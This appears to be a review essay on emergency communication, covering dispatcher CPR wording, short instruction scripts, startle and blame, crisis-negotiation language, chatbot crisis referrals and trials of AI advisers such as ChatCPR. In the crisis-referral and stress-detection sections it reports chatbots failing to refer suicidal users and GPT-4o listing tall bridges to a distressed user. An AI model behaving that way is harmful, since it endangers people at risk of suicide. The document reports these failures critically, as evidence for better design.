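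The question may work poorly because it leaves a medical decision to someone who has no way of making it, and because "no" is an easy answer. "We" may also help because a person who is alone with the patient learns that someone will share the task.

However, the dispatchers chose their own words, possibly to suit the caller. Someone who already sounds reluctant is more likely to hear a tentative question. Perera, Birnie and colleagues (2023), in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, interviewed ten emergency call-takers in Western Australia. One described being firm and fast when the patient is a newborn, but slower with someone who has found their father and thinks he may have been there a while. In the Copenhagen calls, dispatchers also changed their style with the caller's state.

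Only a lot of such tailoring could explain the whole gap. Suppose that wording has no effect, and that 98% of willing callers and 30% of reluctant ones agree whatever the dispatcher says. To produce the observed figures, about 81% of the callers who heard "do you want to" would have to be reluctant, compared with 1.5% of those who heard "we are going to". Dispatchers are unlikely to spot reluctance that accurately before they have even mentioned CPR. The words therefore probably account for some of the difference, but a change of phrase is unlikely to raise agreement by the full 54 points. Smyth and colleagues say that changing "do you want to" to "we need to" increased the number of people who received CPR, but an observational study of agreement can't establish that. Randomly assigning the wording to dispatchers would show how much of the difference it causes.

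People who refuse at first often change their minds. Of the 66 callers who initially declined, 25 (38%) agreed after the dispatcher tried again. In *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2020) used 65 Australian calls to study how such conversations go. Some callers said that they could not do CPR ("I can't do it"), while others gave an opinion ("I think it's too late"). Explaining the purpose, as in "this is to help him in the meantime", seemed to persuade callers who had given an opinion, whereas telling them "it's up to you" did not.

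Explaining why an action matters doesn't always persuade people either. In a Chinese study that Imbriaco and colleagues review, some callers still refused to perform CPR after the dispatcher explained why it was important, because they believed only medical professionals could help. Others feared hurting the patient or doing CPR wrong.

### One action per prompt

Once a caller has agreed, the instructions have to be simple enough for a frightened person to keep in mind. Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, tested this with 42 Thai students who had never learned CPR. Each student made a simulated emergency call and treated a manikin. Half heard the 21-step national script. The others heard a 16-step script with one action in each prompt, emphasis on key words, fewer explanations and brief encouragement.

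| Result | 21-step script | 16-step script |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the arrest within 60 seconds | 47.6% | 90.5% |
| Median time to recognition | 74 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Median mental effort, rated from 1 to 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Pressed at least 5 cm deep | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Pressed 100–120 times a minute | 2 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Let the chest rise fully | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

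The shorter script led to faster recognition and less effort. The 60-second threshold probably exaggerates the gain in recognition, because the published quartiles imply that several students in the 21-step group took exactly 60 seconds. The difference in time to first compression was not significant (p = 0.217), but with so few students, a real gain of 72 seconds could fail to reach significance.

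It's hard to say which change helped, because the short script also left out checking the patient's address and some safety questions. Tippayanate and colleagues dropped the address on purpose, to concentrate on the CPR instructions, but part of the time saved may come from asking fewer questions rather than from the wording. A real dispatcher cannot skip the address unless someone or something else supplies it. In Copenhagen, a separate call centre finds the caller's location before passing on the call. An assistant on a phone could send the location itself, so the caller wouldn't have to give it.

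Neither script produced good CPR. Every student pressed too lightly, and 37 of the 42 pressed too slowly, even though they were in a calm room with nobody's life at stake. Since stress does more harm under heavy mental load, the shorter script might help more in a real emergency than it did here, but the experiment did not test that.

### Too many words, and too few

Talking to someone who is doing chest compressions can make them stop. In *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, Sanfridsson, Sparrevik and colleagues (2019) watched eight people aged 73 to 80 do CPR on a manikin while a dispatcher guided them by phone and a drone brought a defibrillator. When the dispatcher gave them a lot of information about the drone in long sentences, they stopped compressions to listen. Short phrases such as "you're doing a good job" seemed to help them continue. Those who later said they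 had felt stressed misinterpreted instructions more often.

Silence has the same effect. When the dispatcher paused in the Thai simulation, most of the students stopped pressing. Students also often waited for confirmation before starting a step. Untrained rescuers seem to need a dispatcher who keeps talking but makes few demands.

Counting aloud is an obvious candidate. One number every 0.55 seconds, for 110 compressions a minute, fills the silence, gives the rescuer nothing to work out and sets the pace that nearly all the students missed. However, neither simulation tested counting, and both observed small groups.

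Depth is harder to put into words. A beginner told to press "five centimetres" has to estimate the distance while pressing, and the students had trouble judging depth. "Push as hard as you can" removes the need to estimate. A strong rescuer might then press further than 6 cm, but pressing too lightly seems to be the more common mistake among beginners. Smyth and colleagues report that studies suggest simpler instructions lead to an earlier start and better CPR, but they do not think the evidence supports any particular wording. Telling callers to put the phone down sounds sensible, but it made no difference to the quality of their CPR.

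### When a refusal should stand

"We are going to do CPR" may work partly because it gives the caller no obvious chance to refuse. That is useful when only fear is holding the caller back, but wrong when the caller has a good reason to refuse. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes the dispatcher and "a willing caller" as a team, and a dispatcher who uses directive wording can take that willingness for granted.

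In the Copenhagen calls, 47 of the 655 callers refused. Good reasons not to act were nearly as common. A do-not-resuscitate order came up in 9 calls, and the patient was obviously dead in 29, though some calls may fall into more than one of these groups.

If the caller says "I can't", the assistant should find out why. In 160 of the Copenhagen calls, the caller could not move the patient. Smyth and colleagues advise against moving a patient from a bed to the floor, so the caller can start compressions on the bed and press deeper to allow for the mattress. If the caller is too injured or frail to do compressions, or the place is dangerous, the assistant should stop asking and look for someone else who can help.

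A caller who says "It's too late" may be right or wrong, however certain they are. In one call studied by Alfsen and colleagues, a man described his friend as "completely blue and completely dead", yet the resuscitation succeeded. An assistant should ask what the caller can see. A blue face is no reason to withhold resuscitation, but a body that is already stiff is a definite sign of death.

If a daughter says her father has a do-not-resuscitate order, the assistant should stop urging her to resuscitate him, because he has already decided. *Part 3 Ethics* (Elmer, 2025) states that health professionals should honour portable medical orders about life-sustaining treatment. The statement does not cover relatives or software, but an assistant that pressed the daughter to override her father's recorded wishes would wrong them both. The assistant can't check the document, so it should tell the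 dispatcher what she has said.

With a life at stake, there is a strong case for asking again when a caller refuses, and 25 of the 66 callers who first declined changed their minds. But the other 41 never agreed, and continued pressure is hard on someone who may be about to watch a relative die. Giving one reason and asking once more seems a fair limit, though no experiment has established how many times to ask. A caller who still refuses can unlock the door or wave down the ambulance.

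Directive wording suits CPR because the need is urgent and a wrong diagnosis does little harm. It would be reckless to use the same tone to tell someone to drag a casualty out of a crashed car.

### Rewriting a wordy reply

Suppose that the daughter shouts, "He's not waking up, what do I do?" and the assistant gives this invented but typical reply:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. It sounds as though your father may be in cardiac arrest, which means that his heart has stopped pumping blood. If you feel comfortable doing so, you might want to start CPR. Place the heel of one hand on the centre of his chest with the other hand on top, keep your arms straight, and press down 5 to 6 centimetres at 100 to 120 compressions a minute, letting the chest rise fully each time. You should also call an ambulance and find out whether there is a defibrillator nearby. Would you like me to explain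 any of these steps in more detail?

The medical advice is sound if he is in cardiac arrest. But the reply is 110 words long and takes 33 seconds to say at 0.3 seconds a word. The daughter hears "start CPR" after 12 seconds and "call an ambulance" after 26. By then she has also heard six instructions about her hands, her arms and his chest.

In the version below, the assistant says one line at a time and waits for her to answer or act. This version assumes that nobody has called for help yet and that the phone can dial on speaker and send its location.

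| Prompt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| "I'm calling an ambulance." | The call comes first in the 2025 guidelines. Sanfridsson and colleagues' volunteers found using their own phones the hardest technical step. |
| "Is he awake?" | The original reply diagnosed a cardiac arrest without asking either standard question. |
| "Is he breathing normally?" | Kirby and colleagues show how a "yes" can hide a problem, so only a clear yes counts. |
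| "We're going to do CPR." | This replaces "if you feel comfortable", which resembles the wording with the lowest agreement in Riou and colleagues' calls. |
| "Lay him flat on his back." | Tippayanate and colleagues' shorter script had one action per prompt. |
| "Kneel beside his chest." | Many of the students knelt too close to the manikin. |
| "Put the heel of one hand on the middle of his chest." | The students often placed their hands too low. |
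| "Put your other hand on top." | This was part of a 43-word sentence in the original. |
| "Keep your arms straight." | Poor posture contributed to the students' shallow compressions. |
| "Push down as hard as you can." | No student reached 5 cm, and a beginner can't measure depth while pressing. |
| "One, two, three, four …" | Most students stopped when the voice stopped, and nearly all were too slow. |
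| "Keep going. Help is on its way." | Short encouragement helped in the drone simulation, while long sentences interrupted compressions. |

This version leaves out the definition of cardiac arrest because it doesn't help her do anything. If she says it's too late, the assistant can then give a reason: "This is to help him until the ambulance comes." The assistant says help is on its way only after the dispatcher confirms it, and doesn't guess how long the ambulance will take. The people Perera and colleagues interviewed weren't supposed to give callers an arrival time either, because the situation can change.

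The question about a defibrillator is also left out, because the daughter is alone. In the drone simulation, lone rescuers who fetched a defibrillator from 50 metres away left the manikin without compressions for a median of 94 seconds. If a neighbour arrives, the assistant can send them to get one.

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. The counting and the prompt about depth most need a trial with a manikin that records each compression, since they address the faults that the shorter script did not fix. The assistant may not get far down the list, because it should stop talking when the dispatcher answers. Two voices giving the same instructions in different words would bring back the mental load that the short prompts removed.

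## Can an intervention itself upset or harm the person?

Even a correct, well-timed and short message can make someone perform worse if it startles them, blames them, or comes in a voice that clashes with their mood. For a person in emotional crisis, the conversation itself is the help, and a badly chosen word may end the conversation.

### Startle and surprise

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested whether surprise makes pilots worse at a manoeuvre they have just practised. Twenty airline pilots rehearsed recovering from stalls in a moving simulator, then faced the same stall twice, knowing only one time that it was coming. The other time, the researchers led them to believe that a different experiment, on sensory illusions, had begun. They then asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale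 next to the throttle, just as the aircraft stalled.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down firmly and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

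Surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to a stall, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it. Every pilot recovered safely, but none followed more of the steps when surprised. Part of the delay must come from looking away from the instruments. An assistant that asks users how they feel at the wrong moment would distract them in the same way. The extra 2.1 seconds is as long as it takes to say seven words, so a surprised person has much less time to listen to a warning than one who is ready for it.

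This is only indirect evidence about loud alerts. The stall caused the surprise, and on scales from 0 to 10, the pilots' ratings rose by seven points for surprise and three for startle. Landman and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which a startling stimulus slowed pilots' responses, but other experiments have found that startle has little effect, or even improves performance under heavy load.

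A designer can make an alarm sound more urgent by making it louder, higher or faster. Sudden loudness is the riskiest because it can startle people. The FAA recommends a gradual onset, which delays an alarm by no more than a tenth of the time it takes to say one word. It is harder to say how urgent an alarm should sound, but the sensible rule is to match the danger, because people learn to discount an alarm that sounds more serious than the problem usually is.

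Training can help professionals recover from startle. In a simulator experiment for EASA, airline pilots who used a technique for managing startle gathered information better after an unexpected event. A bystander has no such training, so an assistant should say a quiet word or two before giving an instruction, unless there is no time.

### Blame and rudeness

*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) studied 24 teams from the neonatal intensive care units of four Israeli hospitals. Each team of one doctor and two nurses treated a mannequin representing a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. The teams believed a foreign expert was watching by webcam, but the expert's comments were recordings.

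Before the simulation, the expert told 13 of the teams that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes in, he added that staff like those he had seen in the country "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral comments. None of his remarks were about the teams' own work.

Three judges, who did not know which teams had been insulted, rated everyone from 1 to 5. Members of the insulted teams scored 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the others. They also shared less information, which was associated with worse diagnosis, and asked each other for help less, which was associated with worse procedures. The same judges rated all of these behaviours, so a generally poor impression of a team could explain some of these associations. The simple comparison of scores also overstates its certainty, because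 it treats 72 people as independent although they worked in threes. But a second experiment, *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), tested 39 teams with a rude mother instead of a rude expert. The National Academy of Medicine reports that rudeness again harmed diagnosis and treatment.

An assistant may well have to tell someone that they are doing something wrong. *Don't Blame me I am Only the Driver* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2004) compared three ways of doing this with 36 people in a driving game. A recorded voice blamed the driver ("You are driving too fast"), the driver and the car together ("We are driving too fast"), or the road ("These curves require slow speed"). The drivers also had to respond whenever they heard a horn.

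Drivers who heard the voice blame the road responded fastest, even faster than when they drove without a voice. Drivers whom the voice blamed directly felt less alert and liked the car less. The study was small, with 12 people in each group. The voice also made its remarks at random, so it often accused drivers of mistakes they had not made, and a deserved correction might do less harm.

Dispatchers seem to get more agreement when they say "we are going to do CPR", but "we" did not have the same advantage in criticism of drivers. Jonsson and colleagues suspect that drivers heard it as an attempt to soften the criticism. Blaming the road, as in "These curves require slow speed", leaves the driver to work out what to do. "Slow down, sharp bend" puts the action first and blames nobody. An assistant can likewise say "Push harder" to a rescuer whose compressions are too shallow, without adding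 "You're not pressing hard enough".

### A voice that clashes with the mood

The same research group then varied the emotion in the voice. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (2005), Jonsson, Nass and colleagues showed 40 adults about five minutes of either happy or disturbing film clips, then had them play a driving game. During the game, a recorded "virtual passenger" made 36 remarks, such as asking how they thought the car was performing. The words were always the same, but half of the drivers in each mood heard an energetic, happy voice and half a subdued, sad one.

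Drivers whose car's voice matched their mood had less than half as many accidents as the others, although they talked to it more. An excerpt on Boing Boing, *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010), explains that processing an emotion different from one's own takes mental effort, and that upset drivers felt the cheerful voice lacked empathy.

The evidence for this effect is thin, though Jonsson and colleagues call it "enormous". Each combination of mood and voice had only ten drivers, and the reported test statistic gives p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. Drivers whose mood matched the voice also responded faster to a horn, but not significantly. The voice made small talk, so drivers had no instructions to follow, and the upsetting clips made people unhappy but did not put them in danger.

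The voice that suited upset drivers was subdued, much closer to a calm dispatcher than to a panicking relative. The experiment is therefore better read as a reason to avoid a bright tone than as a reason to sound frightened when the user is frightened. A cheerful "Great question!" would jar on the daughter in the kitchen. Jonsson and colleagues also warn that a voice that changes too quickly with the user's emotions would add to cognitive load, so one steady, low-key tone is safer.

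### Words that people in crisis resist

Police negotiators often speak to people who are threatening suicide and do not want to talk to them. Rein Sikveland and Elizabeth Stokoe study recordings of these encounters using conversation analysis, which examines how each speaker responds to what the other has just said. Their main collection is 31 hours of British police negotiations from 14 cases.

*Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis* (2020) found that people in crisis were more likely to reject an offer to "talk" than an offer to "speak". Both they and the negotiators tended to use "talk" when judging whether dialogue was worthwhile. *A Cry for "Help"* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2023) found that people typically rejected offers of "help" too. Negotiators made more progress when they said things could be "sorted out", or described help as something the person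 could do for themselves.

Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe (2018) show in *Overcoming suicidal persons' resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations* that challenging a suicidal person's reasoning can move the conversation forward, although standard guidance advises negotiators against it. In an American emergency call described in The Psychologist's *How do you get someone in crisis to choose life?* (2023), a man mentioned that his girlfriend was going to have a baby, and the call-taker asked whether that was a reason not to jump.

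Negotiators choose such moments carefully, sometimes together with colleagues. In another case that The Psychologist describes, a man on a bridge threatened to jump if anyone mentioned his mother again. The negotiators withdrew to discuss this and decided that she was the key. One of them then told him that his mother sounded really important to him, and paused. He came off the bridge soon afterwards. An assistant that used the same sentence without the negotiators' judgement could do great harm.

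According to advice from the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), expert negotiators listen much more than they speak and pause before taking their turn. In coaching chest compressions, by contrast, a pause can make a beginner stop. An assistant built to reply as soon as the user stops speaking would take away the time a person in crisis needs to continue speaking.

Even a question meant to detect danger can discourage an honest answer. *Identifying, communicating, and de-escalating risk in high-stakes settings* (Albury, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on 153 questions that British clinicians asked about suicide and self-harm. Most were yes-or-no questions whose wording invited a "no", for instance by including "any", "ever" or "at all". One person with experience of such questions said, "You’re not supposed to say yes". "Are you thinking about ending your life?"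 is a better question than "You're not having any thoughts of hurting yourself, are you?"

These studies are closer to real crises than any laboratory experiment, but they cannot show that the choice of a word saved someone's life. Nobody assigned the wording at random, so negotiators may have said "talk" to people who were already more hostile. Most negotiations also end safely whatever the negotiator says. Albury and colleagues, who include Stokoe, report that police trained on these findings described better results, but acknowledge that testimonials are limited evidence. The findings also come from conversations in British English with people who may have had good reason to distrust the police officer they faced. An assistant should treat the findings as a reason to try another word after a refusal.

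### When a chatbot brings up a crisis line

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). Chatbots commonly, but not reliably, respond to such disclosures with a crisis line number.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists judged how seven chatbots handled a scripted conversation with a suicidal user. Only three gave a specific phone number. Gemini mentioned the US suicide hotline several times. Claude and a Character.ai chatbot each gave a number only in their second reply after the user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the user could not tap it to call. The therapists also disliked vague appeals such as the chatbot Pi's "please don't do that". They wanted the chatbots to be more directive and to assess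 the danger properly.

Those were earlier versions of the chatbots, but the problem persists. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a digest by an app maker, cites a test in which a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

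Less is known about what users do after a referral. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) collected accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of getting it from other people. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. In all, 16% of respondents said they simply went to sleep after the exchange. The researchers count this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though they would have preferred a more positive step. The figure is weak evidence about referrals in particular, and a survey cannot include anyone who died.

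One reason to refer someone early is that a chatbot cannot sit with them or take them to hospital. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide. She had told an older version of the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. When nobody else knows, the chatbot may have the only chance to suggest someone who can help. A phone number takes one line, and a person who ignores it at first may use it an hour later.

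A scripted referral can sound like a dismissal. People in crisis often resist when a trained negotiator offers "help", and they may react the same way when software offers a helpline number. The referral may also serve to protect the organisation rather than the person. A former police negotiator told The Psychologist that protecting the organisation is part of the job, since a family could sue if an officer never said "don't do it". Clinicians told researchers that formulaic risk assessments similarly make staff feel safer but are not a valid way to assess risk. A referral may also fail to lead to care. *Between Help and Harm* notes that nearly half of the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000.

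The two sides are partly arguing about different behaviour. The objections apply mainly to a chatbot that repeats the number and offers nothing else, while the therapists complained that the number came late or never. A chatbot can give the number early and then continue the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) takes four principles from clinical guidance and suicide-prevention training: a chatbot should name specific sources of help, acknowledge its limits compared with a person, ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, and persist more when the disclosure is more severe.

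The question about what is stopping them seems the most valuable, because it lets the assistant and the user discuss the reason for a refusal. Someone who fears that a helpline will send the police needs a different answer from someone who has no private place to call from. On present evidence, when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, an assistant should immediately give a number they can tap to call, ask what is stopping them if they refuse, and stay in the conversation. A randomised comparison of this approach with repeated referrals would be more useful than further counts of how often chatbots mention a hotline.

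People under acute stress may find it easier to accept help from a friend than from a stranger. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that connects a user at risk with someone they have chosen. NPR points out that someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up, so an assistant should offer such a feature when the user is well.

### Can an assistant tell that someone is stressed?

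An assistant has to detect a user's emotional state before it can adapt to it. In *Integrating uncertainty-aware stress detection with spoken dialogue-based interaction for human-centered stress management*, Sheth, Schneider and Hassan trained two kinds of model to tell stress from a resting state, using the skin's electrical activity and the time between heartbeats. The models were right 76% and 75% of the time. They worked best with 60 seconds of data, which is long enough for a dispatcher to say 200 words.

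Suppose such a detector correctly classifies 76% of stressed people and 76% of calm people. If someone is stressed for one minute in every 20 of an ordinary day, only about one in seven of its stress warnings will be correct. In an emergency where nine people in ten are stressed, nearly all its warnings will be correct, but about three quarters of the people it classes as calm will also be stressed. In that emergency, an assistant would do better to ignore the detector and assume that everyone is stressed.

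Body signals also have causes other than distress. Giving chest compressions, for example, would raise anyone's pulse. In Landman and colleagues' simulator study, pilots' heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not they had expected the stall, so an assistant could not have used heart rate to tell which pilots were about to struggle.

Crying and screaming are easy to hear, but someone with a quiet voice may also be distressed. Software that recognises emotion in speech often learns from actors, whose fear may be easier to hear than real fear. In text, a message may imply danger without stating it. Moen's digest includes a test in which GPT-4o listed tall bridges for a user who had just mentioned losing a job.

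Asking directly may not reveal the danger either. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* points out that people may not answer questions about suicide truthfully. Professionals often misjudge the danger too. Albury and colleagues cite a UK inquiry in which four out of five people who died by suicide had been rated at low or no risk. That group can contain most of the deaths because it contains most of the patients, but a low rating is no reason to drop the subject.

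Sheth and colleagues' system asks the user when it is unsure. That suits someone at a desk, but a surgeon who hears "You seem stressed" while tying off an artery has to stop and consider whether it is true. The surgeon probably already knows if it is, and if it isn't, the assistant has interrupted needlessly and given the surgeon a reason to distrust its next message. Like the warnings that blamed the driver, the remark is about the person and leaves out the problem.

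In an emotional crisis, naming a feeling can show that the listener has understood, and AFSP recommends acknowledging emotions when summing up what someone has said. But naming the wrong feeling shows that the listener has misunderstood. An assistant can reduce that risk by using the person's own words. If they have said they can't face tomorrow, it can ask what is happening tomorrow without diagnosing anything.

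## Have AI advisers helped in emergencies?

An AI adviser helps in an emergency only if someone acts differently because of it. Many studies measure only how often the AI is right. A randomised trial in Copenhagen also measured what emergency dispatchers did with an AI's warnings.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second during an emergency call, based on the conversation so far. Once the estimate passed a set threshold, the system could alert the dispatcher, who was a nurse or paramedic.

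The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The model processed 169,049 calls, about three quarters of those the centre received, because its servers were too small and kept going down. Whenever the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed the alert to the dispatcher or hid it. The researchers excluded false alarms, calls in which someone had already begun CPR, and a few other kinds, such as repeat calls about the same patient, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

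| Result | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from the model's alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

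The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and dispatchers who saw the alerts were no faster. Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but it also raised far more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its warnings were correct, mainly because fewer than 1 call in 100 was about a cardiac arrest. The dispatchers' own suspicions were correct 55.8% of the time.

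The trial had less chance of finding a benefit than its size suggests. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged, so acting on every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. The published counts give a 95% interval for the true effect from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and what they learned from the alerts may have helped them when the alerts were hidden.

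### Why the alerts changed so little

The model's alert came only about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest unaided. Without CPR, survival falls by about 2–3% in that time, which limits what the alerts could have achieved. But the short lead doesn't explain why dispatchers failed to gain even those 20 seconds, or why they missed 22 arrests altogether with an alert on the screen. Dispatchers recognised arrests 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so most apparently carried on with their own questions as if nothing had appeared.

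Distrust is a better explanation for those. Alert fatigue from sheer numbers seems unlikely, since the whole centre saw only about five of the trial's alerts a day, but more than four in five were false. Dispatchers usually reached the same conclusion as the model. They had already sent a full cardiac-arrest response to about two thirds of the false alarms, and they recognised nearly all the true arrests. The remaining calls, where an alert would have had to change the dispatcher's mind, included 54 real arrests and 1,519 false alarms, so the model was right in only about 3% of them.

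This figure is rough, because dispatchers may have sent a full response for other reasons, but it suggests that dispatchers who overruled the model were usually right. It also shows that a warning system's positive predictive value can overstate its usefulness. Warnings matter most when the user would otherwise have acted differently, and the share of true warnings may be much lower in those cases.

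Even a warning that is rarely right can be worth a quick check, but the trial's protocol only let dispatchers ignore an alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. Obeying every alert would have meant 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, although it would have raised the total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7%. The protocol could also have let dispatchers ask the caller again whether the patient was breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and rechecks the answer they most often misread.

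The display may have contributed too. The alert was conspicuous on the dispatcher's main screen but did not interrupt the work, so a dispatcher could carry on without responding. A pop-up that required a response might have had more effect, as it did in the trial of suicide-risk alerts. A sound would have competed with the caller's voice. The results do not show which dispatchers saw an alert and dismissed it and which never noticed it.

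Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training in how to use the alerts, and they also want a more specific model. The disagreement figure makes a more specific model look more promising, because training dispatchers to obey alerts that are nearly always wrong when the two disagree would be hard to justify and probably wouldn't last.

### ChatCPR

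An AI could also advise the caller directly, without a dispatcher. Earlier attempts were unimpressive, and Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* recommended using the emergency services instead. ChatCPR, an open-source system, is a much stronger candidate. Its developers published their results in JAMA Internal Medicine in May 2026.

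*ChatCPR* (Desai, Ayers and Horvat, 2026), an interview with the tool's developers, describes two stages of testing. The developers first gave six general-purpose models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Llama and Mixtral) simulated cardiac arrests and scored their coaching against checklists. The models averaged about 90% on basic steps, such as saying where to press and how fast, and about 70% on advanced steps, such as telling the rescuer to let the chest rise fully. The developers then built ChatCPR from the protocols used to train emergency dispatchers and from published evidence on CPR, and it scored 100% on both basic and advanced steps.

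For the second stage, the team used public recordings of real emergency calls in which a dispatcher coached someone through CPR, and compared the dispatcher's words with what ChatCPR would have said. ChatCPR scored higher in every comparison, by 15 percentage points on basic steps and 36 on advanced ones. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that ChatCPR scored 99–100% on these calls, which implies scores of about 85% and 64% for the dispatchers. The Safar Center for Resuscitation Research's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* reports that the gap was widest in assessing the patient, explaining how deep and fast to press, and reminding the rescuer to let the chest rise.

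The university's headline overstates the evidence, because ChatCPR did not guide any bystanders in these tests. The callers on the recordings were answering a dispatcher, and nobody knows whether they would have answered ChatCPR the same way, understood it sooner or hung up. The dispatchers were also sending an ambulance and calming the caller while they gave instructions, and a checklist of CPR steps does not measure either task.

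Checklist scoring also favours complete answers, which can work against a frightened listener. An adviser that mentions every step scores 100% whether it takes one minute or three, so the long reply to the daughter in the kitchen would have scored well. The Thai students recognised the arrest sooner with a shorter script, but none of them pressed the chest deep enough with either script.

The comparison used only calls in which the dispatcher had got as far as coaching CPR, so it cannot show how ChatCPR would handle a caller like the woman whose "Yes, I hope" misled a Danish dispatcher. ChatCPR's developers also imagine people asking their phone, "Help me do CPR". Someone who asks this has already worked out that CPR is needed, so the assistant does not have to decide whether to interrupt.

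Desai, Ayers and Horvat write that trials with real callers are still needed to measure how soon compressions start and whether more patients survive. They also call for research on how panicked people use a voice assistant amid crying and background noise. They add that it is unclear how the laws protecting bystanders who give CPR would apply when an AI gives the instructions.

A trial that measured survival would have to be very large. Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* puts survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital at roughly 9% in the United States. If an AI coach raised that to 11%, it would save thousands of lives a year nationwide, but a trial would need about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting them would take more than eight years at the rate the Copenhagen system logged arrests. A trial that measured time to the first compression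 could be far smaller and should probably come first, ideally after manikin tests with people who have never learned CPR.

### A contrast from routine care

Clinicians in a calmer setting have changed their decisions in response to AI warnings. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows one of three colours. Green means it found no problem. Yellow marks a moderate concern, and the clinician can choose whether to read the message. Red marks a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must look at the message before continuing but can reject it.

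*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of records reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with an AI decision-support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The change in how clinicians responded to red warnings is more relevant here. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The share fell to about 20% after Penda had respected colleagues promote the tool, tracked how each clinician responded and recognised those who used it well. The Copenhagen researchers regretted not doing more of this kind of work.

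The comparison with emergency dispatch is limited because a clinician in a consulting room can take a minute to reread a note, a minute that a dispatcher with a screaming caller on the line does not have. AI Consult also looks for errors of any kind, which are much more common in busy clinics than cardiac arrests are among emergency calls. Clinicians who used it made fewer errors, but there was no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

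### What emergency centres use now

According to a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications, 42% of US emergency centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI in December 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). "Evaluating" may only mean considering a product, so the share of centres using AI on live emergency calls is probably much lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

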